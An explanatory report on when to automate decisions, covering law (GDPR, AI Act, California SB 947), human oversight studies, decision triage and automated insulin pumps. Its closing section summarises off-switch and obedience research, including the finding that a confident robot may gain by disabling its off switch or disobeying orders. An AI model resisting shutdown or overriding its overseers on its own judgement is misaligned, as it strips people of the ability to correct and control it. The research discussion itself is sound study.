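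In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, the chance to take part, individual treatment and the effects on society. He found that none justified a right covering all cases. Human officials also sort people into categories, and they can't always explain their decisions. Huq would instead let people go to court to enforce a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 20 out of every 100 people given a 20 per cent risk go on to do what it predicts.

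Evidence from bail hearings supports Huq's argument. The judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied had usually decided before the hearing began, so defendants got a human decision but had little chance to influence it. A defendant who could correct errors in the file before a machine scored it might have more influence on the result.

Huq's alternative works only for predictions. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments because she missed an interview, and she explains that her son was in hospital. Somebody has to decide whether that is a good enough reason. No later event will show whether the decision was right, so there is nothing to calibrate a score against. Even here, only people who face a refusal need a hearing, since hardly anyone asks for one when the office agrees to pay.

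### Working out moral questions for oneself

Some decisions depend on what is right as well as on the facts. In 2009 the philosopher Alison Hills argued that a person who accepts a moral answer on trust may know that an act is wrong without understanding why. On her account, moral understanding includes being able to explain the reasons and apply them to similar cases.

Suppose a nurse asks a program whether to tell a patient's daughter how ill he is, and the program correctly advises her to do so because he has agreed to it. The nurse follows the advice without reading the reason. The next week another patient's daughter asks, but this patient has asked for privacy. Without the reason, the nurse can't see that the cases differ. She could do the right thing by consulting the program again, but she couldn't explain her decision to either family or notice if the program was wrong. If most people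 relied on such a program, they would be like Bainbridge's plant operators, who had to judge a machine using a skill they no longer practised.

David Enoch, another philosopher, defended moral deference in 2014. He thinks people should defer when they know someone else's moral judgement is more reliable than their own and a mistake would harm a third party, because refusing would expose the third party to a greater risk of being wronged. In the example, the nurse would be developing her own moral judgement by putting her patients at greater risk. She could instead defer today and work out the reasons this evening, so that her patients get the better decision and she still gains some understanding.

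Enoch's argument depends on knowing who is more reliable, which is hard to check for moral advice. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's record with the weather, but people who disagree about assisted dying would also disagree about which of a program's past answers on it were right. Asking the program for arguments, which the user can assess, would be more sensible than asking for a verdict.

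### The case for delegating

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that people can delegate decisions without giving up freedom. A patient who understands her options and tells the surgeon to do whatever he thinks best has made a choice. If the hospital forces her to pick a treatment herself, supposedly for her own good, it overrides that choice. Defenders of active choice usually object to this kind of paternalism.

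Delegating also saves attention for other things. Someone who makes 30 small decisions a day, at two minutes each, spends an hour a day on them, or about nine working weeks a year. If a program could make half of those decisions and do no worse, the person would have more than four extra weeks for their children or for choosing a career, which Mill would presumably think a better use of their judgement.

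Sunstein's argument is stronger when people know they have delegated. Someone who buys and sets a thermostat has chosen to let it control the boiler, but an employee who never noticed the pension default has made no choice, although the default may still benefit them. Sunstein also accepts that making choices helps people learn what they want and get better at choosing, so there are good reasons to ask people to decide when their circumstances differ a lot and they will face similar choices again.

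Delegating a task can also defeat its purpose. In his paper on AI assistants, Danaher discusses apps that automatically send affectionate texts to the user's partner. Critics of these apps point out that such a message matters largely because somebody took the trouble to write it. A well-worded message from an app may therefore be worth less than a clumsy one the user wrote. Paying a gas bill automatically doesn't raise this problem, because the gas company wants only the money.

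### When someone else bears the risk

People can reasonably accept a worse result for themselves to keep control, and experiments show that many do, but they have much less right to accept one for someone else.

In 2017 the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued that once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a person at the wheel will be like a drunk robot, and the law should no longer allow people to drive. Crawford values the skill and freedom of driving, but these benefit the driver, and the pedestrians a careless driver hits don't share in them.

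The risk from one driver is small. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has roughly a 1 in 180 chance of being responsible for a death. If half of the dead are people other than the driver, the chance of killing someone else is about 1 in 370. Suppose, for illustration, that a driverless car would cut that by 80 per cent, though the evidence on deaths is still too thin to say. Each person who kept driving would then cause about 0.002 extra deaths of other people over a lifetime, or about 8,700 a year across 200 million drivers.

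These numbers can support either side. One driver adds about as little risk as many legal pleasures do, but the total of 8,700 deaths a year is more than almost any other pleasure causes. Much depends on whether the people at risk also benefit. Drivers who endanger each other have arguably struck a kind of bargain, one that doesn't include a child walking to school.

The law can restrict human drivers without banning them. A car with stability control still lets its driver choose the route, the lane and the moment to overtake. Automatic emergency braking takes away very little that Crawford values, because it acts when a driver is about to hit something, and hardly any driver wants to do that. Speed limiters that drivers can't override take away rather more, but a driver who does 50 outside a school puts the children there at risk.

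### Laws that require a human

Lawmakers have mostly responded to automated decisions by requiring a person to take part in them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made by a machine alone, 14 emphasised that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

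The best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, another law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

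As Green points out, the word "solely" makes the rule easy to avoid, at least on a literal reading, because an organisation can have someone approve each decision without reading it. Regulators have tried to close this gap. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, for example, considers that Article 22 still covers a decision that a human has merely rubber-stamped. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend.

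The European Commission has proposed to rewrite Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the new version would list the cases in which organisations may use automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company automate a decision that a contract requires, even if a person could have made it. The EU's data protection authorities want to keep automated decisions prohibited in principle. In March 2026, *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft from the member states appeared to have dropped the change. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. The present Article 22 applies until the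 talks finish.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more demanding. It requires the makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and disregard or stop it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

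These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July (Cooley, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. So nobody yet knows how well Article 14 works in practice.

The most recent law is California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a broader version in October 2025, citing "overly broad restrictions" on employers (Mondaq, *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*, 2025). That version would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026).

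From 1 July 2027, a California employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the result. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) also requires the employer to tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the result.

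National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily relies" and that the courts will probably have to settle its meaning. But this gap is harder to exploit than the one in Article 22, because once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system in disciplining a worker, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

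### Does a required human correct anything?

Green thinks most policies that require human oversight of algorithms fail. People oversee algorithms badly, so the requirement does not correct a flawed system, and it gives officials an excuse to adopt one. Much of the evidence that people oversee algorithms badly is like the evidence on bail judges, whose overrides made results worse on average. Green also cites a study of police in London, who judged face-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

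To support the second claim, Green describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing as long as judges had discretion over how to use them. Green's examples show that courts and agencies rely on human discretion when they defend these tools. They don't show that the courts would otherwise have banned the scores, or that defendants would have done better with judges alone, who also make many mistakes. And in Allegheny County, as Green acknowledges, staff did override many of the faulty scores.

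Adding a human reviewer to an automated decision can leave the people it affects with fewer rights. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that some GDPR protections apply only to solely automated decisions. If an official glances at a machine's refusal and signs it, the person refused may therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation than if the machine had decided alone. Much depends on whether a court accepts the glance as meaningful human review.

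EDPS agrees with Green that a person's presence guarantees little, but thinks oversight can work under the right conditions. It takes four of these conditions from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. The table applies these conditions to the three laws, a comparison EDPS did not make.

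| What the overseer needs | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to intervene | Yes, but often only if the person affected asks | Yes, built into the system | Yes, before the employer acts |
| Information about the case | Not specified, though the person affected can give their view | The overseer must be able to interpret the system's output | The data behind the output may be enough |
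| Freedom to overrule | Only in regulators' guidance | The organisation must give the overseer authority | An output that the reviewer rejects can't be used |
| Fitting intentions | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, and the reviewer may work for the employer |

A law can more easily require that people be able to override an automated system than ensure they have the confidence to do it. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a Polish program that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Spain, an audit of software that assesses the risk of domestic violence found that police officers accepted its recommendation 95 per cent of the time. That figure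 alone doesn't show that the officers were careless, since they should nearly always accept the recommendations of a good system.

Intentions may be the hardest condition to meet. EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A reviewer who works for an employer and checks whether it may fire somebody is in much the same position.

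California's rule on information also has a flaw, because it does not require anyone to ask a worker for her explanation before she loses her job. Suppose a warehouse's software marks a worker down for 40 idle minutes when her scanner had in fact broken. A reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find the same 40 minutes and may corroborate the result in good faith, counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did. The worker could have explained the gap, but the law only lists witness interviews, personnel files and other sources that a reviewer may use, and lets the employer choose among them.

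Before an agency uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing, give evidence that any human oversight works, and get approval after a public review. That would probably have helped with Robodebt, because officials would have had to explain in public why they were ignoring their own lawyers' advice. It would help less with a system that seems sound at review but fails later, and a public review can approve a popular but cruel policy. EDPS therefore also recommends regular outside audits, and training in which overseers see the system fail.

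Whether a law should require a person to review each decision depends on the reviewer's purpose. If the purpose is accuracy, the requirement should have to pass the same test as any other veto, and a reviewer who makes the results worse should be removed. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable if the purpose is to give someone a hearing, but then the reviewer has to listen. Article 22 at least gives people a right to state their case when a contract or their consent permits the automated decision. In California, the warehouse worker has a right to a letter with the contact details of somebody she can ask about the decision.

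## How can one decide whether to hand over a particular decision?

An employer, hospital or household can use five tests to decide whether to automate a decision. The tests work best in order, because people need to agree on what a job is for before they can tell whether a machine does it better than people do.

### The tests

A decision can be handed over only if the people affected agree on the goal and someone can measure afterwards whether it was met. The test is whether two people who disagree about a case would accept the same later fact as showing who was right. Spark timing passes, since nobody wants an engine to knock and a sensor can detect it. Choosing patients for extra care passes only with a good measure of illness, and medical spending turned out to be a bad one. If no later fact could settle the matter, as when an official decides whether a child's illness excuses a missed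 interview, a person should decide, though a machine can still gather the documents.

Next, the machine has to produce better final outcomes than people actually achieve now, including their delays and lapses, on the same mix of cases that the machine will get. An improvement in an intermediate measure, such as the shorter stopping distances of anti-lock brakes on wet roads, counts only if other evidence links that measure to the final outcome. The comparison also has to account for how much harm each kind of error does.

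A human reviewer should get a veto only if they catch enough of the machine's errors, and overturn few enough of its right answers, to meet the break-even rule. An organisation can estimate this in advance by testing reviewers on old cases with known answers. Reviewers who fail should not get a veto. If the machine has made better decisions than the human process, it can then act without review. If it hasn't, people should keep making the decisions, perhaps with its advice.

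Errors should also be reversible and open to appeal. Somebody should notice a wrong decision in time to undo it, and one successful appeal should make the organisation check everyone else affected by the same rule. Robodebt failed this test because successful appeals changed nothing for anyone else. Delay can make some errors reversible. For example, an office could hold each automatic debt notice for 30 days and collect nothing once the person objects. Automation can still be appropriate when errors are irreversible, since a driver can't undo a crash any more than a stability controller can, but it needs stronger evidence before wide use.

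The final test is who sets the system's target, since that person may change it later without altering the tested software. A system passes if the people who bear its errors set the target, as a thermostat's owner does, or can replace whoever sets it. It fails if whoever sets the target gains from the errors, as a card company does when customers pay only the minimum. The remedy is to let someone else set the target.

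### Sending some cases to the machine and others to people

People can choose case by case whether to automate a decision, which *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) calls triage. The researchers worked with photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors check for diabetic retinopathy, damage from high blood sugar that can cause blindness. Several doctors had graded each test photograph separately. A group of doctors had also discussed it and agreed on a grade, which the researchers took as the truth.

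Doctors working alone made errors in about 5.5 per cent of cases, and an algorithm in about 4 per cent. But on about 5 per cent of the photographs, the doctors were less likely than the algorithm to be wrong. Dividing the photographs between them in the best way reduced the error rate to about 3.5 per cent.

Some of that gain came from the time the doctors saved. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs and pays doctors for 1,000 readings. If the algorithm takes the 500 it is most likely to get right, the doctors can read each of the others twice for the same money.

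The simplest way to sort the photographs uses only m, the algorithm's estimate of the probability that the patient needs a specialist. The quantity m × (1 − m) is 0.25 when m is one half and almost zero when m is close to 0 or 1, so the clinic sends the photographs with high values to doctors. Sorting this way, Raghu and colleagues found a group, 35 per cent of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors. They then trained one network to predict the algorithm's errors and another to predict the doctors', and the error-free group grew to 44 per cent. Even someone who thinks a machine's error is ten times as bad as a doctor's could hand over those photographs, because the algorithm made no errors on them.

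That zero would probably become a few errors in a new batch of photographs, because the researchers found where the errors began by looking at the same photographs on which they counted them. They also simulated the division using grades that doctors had already given, and a doctor who knows that every photograph in the pile is hard may read them differently.

### Letting the machine narrow the options

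A machine can also narrow the options and leave the choice to a person. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people playing a forest-fire game. At each step, the player chose one burning square on a map of 100 to put out before the fire spread further.

An AI system scored every burning square from 0 to 1, and the player could choose only among squares within a set margin of the highest score. If the top three scores are 1, 0.95 and 0.6, a margin of 0.1 leaves the first two. A margin of 0 leaves the player no choice, and a margin of 1 leaves them every burning square.

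With a margin of about 0.1, players did about 30 per cent better than players with a free choice, and 2.3 per cent better than the AI system playing alone. The 2.3 per cent gain is surprising because the system was far better at the game than unaided people. Players didn't have to judge when to trust the system, because it had already removed the worst options. They could still use what they saw on the map to choose among the rest.

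The researchers picked the best margin after seeing the results for dozens of them, so 2.3 per cent is probably a little high. They also call the game a toy. Outside a game, a person who can see a broken leg can't choose the right answer if the shortlist leaves it out. A hospital that used a shortlist would need to let doctors go outside it, and would then have to check whether their overrides improved outcomes.

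### How to run a fair trial

A fair trial compares people alone, the machine alone, and people with the machine on the same kind of case. Trials often leave out the machine alone, although it can be easy to include. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that a program can record its recommendation without showing it to anyone. Researchers can score those recommendations later if they can learn the right answer whatever the person decided. In bail cases, they often can't.

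The effects of repeated use are harder to account for. People may come to rely on the tool too much, tire of its alerts and ignore them, or learn when it is wrong. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. The table uses invented figures to show what a trial could find in its tenth week.

| Doctors in week ten | Right answers out of 100 |
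|---|---|
| Have never had the tool | 70 |
| Get it for the first time this week | 76 |
| Have had it since week one | 73 |
| Had it for nine weeks and lose it this week | 67 |

The tool's immediate effect is a gain of 6 points. Habituation, the effect of having used it for weeks, reduces that by 3, so a hospital that installs the tool permanently gains 3. The last row shows what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. Doctors who lose the tool do 3 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests that they have lost some skill. A one-week trial would have found only the gain of 6.

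To measure this, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some doctors the tool throughout, giving others no tool, and having the rest start or stop using it at randomly chosen times. Many trials instead randomise each case, so a doctor may get help with one patient and none with the next. If habits carry over, the results are biased, because a doctor who has grown used to the tool no longer represents doctors who work without it.

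The better design needs 20 groups for a ten-week trial, so a small clinic can't run one. A plain comparison between always and never using the algorithm is more efficient when only the overall effect matters. Wang and Baiocchi have tested the design only with formulas and simulations. It also assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial, which is hard to guarantee when software is updated regularly.

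A trial of ordinary size provides little evidence about rare disasters. If 300 patients in a trial have no severe events, the true rate could still be as high as one in a hundred, so someone has to keep counting them after the trial ends.

### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they have to take it. Too little insulin over many years damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Too much can make a person confused or unconscious within an hour or two. Someone who injects insulin has to weigh these risks several times a day.

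An automated insulin system works like a thermostat. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm sets the dose and a small pump delivers the insulin. The manufacturer MiniMed says its 780G system adjusts the dose every five minutes.

Isaacs (2026) reported on *Diabetes Dialogue*, a podcast for clinicians, that users of automated insulin pumps still have to announce meals and exercise, which is why doctors call these systems hybrid. Insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect under the skin, while bread raises glucose sooner, so a pump that waits for the sensor to show the rise always responds too late. The user therefore counts the carbohydrates in a meal and tells the pump before eating, ideally up to 15 minutes before. Exercise lowers glucose, and a pump can stop giving insulin but can't remove what it has already given. Users also change the sensor and the pump's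 tubing, and eat something sugary when their glucose falls too low.

The systems fairly easily meet the requirement of an agreed goal. For most people, doctors aim for 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood, and the sensor records the share of the day spent in that range. Pregnant women need a narrower range, so a system built for the usual one would have the wrong goal for them.

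The trials show clear gains in glucose control. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pools seven randomised trials of one system, Control-IQ. Its users spent 11.75 percentage points more of the day in the target glucose range than people on standard therapy, or nearly three hours. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* reports a six-month trial at 32 centres with people aged 2 to 80. Among those who began with poor control, the automated system lowered HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, by 0.7 percentage points more than injections did. Among those who began with better control, people using the system spent about 70 minutes less per day below the range than those on injections. Gains may be larger in type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. Ali,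 Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, pooled ten trials with 786 people and found that time in range rose by 22 points, or more than five hours a day.

These are all intermediate measures, and none of the trials lasted long enough to count blindness or kidney failure. But there is good evidence linking lower glucose to fewer complications. In 1993 the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which followed 1,441 people with type 1 diabetes for an average of six and a half years, found that those who kept their glucose lower developed far less eye, kidney and nerve disease. They also had about three times as many severe lows. The automated systems seem to lower average glucose without that increase in severe lows, since the trials mostly found that users spent the same or less time below the range.

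There is much less evidence on severe events. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a review of trials, puts the risk of severe low blood sugar on automated systems at 1.7 times that of the comparison group, with a plausible range from 0.6 to 4.6 times, so the trials can't show whether the systems raise or lower that risk. The review also reports eight cases of ketoacidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin, and seven were in young people on automated systems. It gives a ratio of 2.24 with a range of 1.13 to 4.42, which looks too narrow for eight cases. If the systems made no difference and the two groups were the same size, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 per cent of the time, and more often if the group on the systems was larger.

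*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, another review, attributes the ketoacidosis in its trials to tubing failures and improper use, not to the algorithm. This is plausible because most pumps hold only fast-acting insulin, so a blocked tube leaves the user with almost none after a few hours. But patients get the tubing along with the algorithm, so the comparison should include this harm. The finding matters most for training, since a user who knows the signs can change the tube in time.

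A user can't review 288 adjustments a day, many of them made during sleep, but can tell the system that dinner is in ten minutes, which the sensor can't detect. Manufacturers are trying to make even these meal announcements unnecessary. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a trial of MiniMed's next algorithm in which 24 adults completed three three-week phases. The results suggest that it may hold glucose targets without meal announcements. According to diabetes-news' *Spannende Kongress-Neuigkeiten zu AID-Systemen* (2026), a rival system that needs no carbohydrate counting already has European safety certification, after a study of 38 people. Studies this small can show that the idea works, but they are far too small to rule out serious harm.

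Errors are partly reversible. The algorithm can cut the dose when glucose falls, and the user can eat sugar, as long as they are awake and thinking clearly.

Official guidance now treats automated insulin delivery as the normal choice. The American Diabetes Association already preferred it for type 1 diabetes in 2025, according to Omnipod's *2025 ADA standards of care*, a page from a pump manufacturer. Close Concerns' *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care* reports that the association's 2026 standards call it "the preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes and extend this preference to people with type 2 who inject insulin several times a day. ACP's *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released* (2025) adds that patients no longer have to meet treatment prerequisites.

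*New guidance on 'artificial pancreas' technology for pregnant women*, a draft from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, requires that the device allow blood glucose targets within the pregnancy range and give at least 5 per cent more time in range than standard care. Specialist teams should train the women who use it, and clinicians should repeat the offer from time to time to those who declined. Under these rules, doctors set the range and the woman decides whether to use the device. This is a reasonable way to divide the decisions, since she bears most of the risk.

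### When should a machine let a person stop it?

An insulin pump stops when its user switches it off. A more capable machine might be able to prevent that. Computer scientists have used simple models to work out when a machine that serves a person should let that person switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action and doesn't know how good or bad it would be for a person. The robot is programmed to maximise the benefit to that person, who does know. It can act at once, bypassing its off switch; announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

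Suppose a robot estimates that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the robot instead waits for a person who never makes mistakes, that person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The robot can never do worse by deferring to such a person, because they stop the action only when it would cause a loss.

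If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate q, whether the action is good or bad, the good action contributes 9 × (1 − q) and the bad one −2q, for a total of 9 − 11q. Deferring beats acting only if this total is more than 7, so q has to be below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. The break-even rule gives the same limit when it includes the harm of each error.

The limit depends heavily on the robot's confidence. If it puts the chance of a good result at 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring to a person who errs with probability q is worth 9.9 − 10.1q, so deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. A completely certain robot, by its own estimate, gains nothing by deferring and loses if the person ever errs. This is dangerous when the confidence is misplaced. If the true chance is still 0.9 and the person errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot goes ahead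 and averages 7, whereas deferring would average 7.9.

A robot is sometimes right to refuse to be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school alone, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. Designers also can't just make a robot doubt everything so that it accepts being switched off, because it would then choose its actions badly. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

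The model rests on strong assumptions:

- The robot really does aim at the person's benefit.
- The person can see what the action is worth.
- Waiting costs nothing, which is false for a pump whose user is asleep.
- There is only one decision, and the person's response is the robot's only source of information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had another way to learn about the action, it might do best to disable the switch, learn that way, and then decide for itself. Others have since rebuilt the model with sounder assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a person with limited reasoning ability who sends the robot a message about what they want, and finds that the person has no reason to lie.

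*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and tries to work out from them what the person wants. If people never made mistakes, the best robot would always obey. Because people do make mistakes, a robot with an accurate picture of their aims does better by sometimes disobeying, and eventually follows an order only when it is the best option. For example, if a driver has sent her car along the coast road on twenty mornings and then picks the motorway on a clear, quiet day, the car might reasonably suspect a mistake.

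However, the robot needs an accurate model of what people care about. If the car's model includes only time and fuel, and assumes that drivers want to save both, the car treats every order to take the coast road as a mistake and takes the motorway each morning against its owner's wishes. In the simulations, a robot whose model left out something people cared about could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. Including irrelevant considerations made the robot somewhat more obedient, but it was still useful. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many considerations rather than too few.

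Milli and colleagues also propose a check. The robot obeys the first ten orders and, for each one, works out whether it would have chosen the same action based on that order alone. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should always obey from then on. In the simulations, this fixed the problem for the robot with the incomplete model and made the others perform only slightly worse. They conclude that designers should for now err on the side of obedience.

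The tests used simulated people, who shared the robot's goal and gave mostly sensible orders. Both models also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But dangerously low blood sugar raises the stakes and also impairs judgement, so people make more mistakes.
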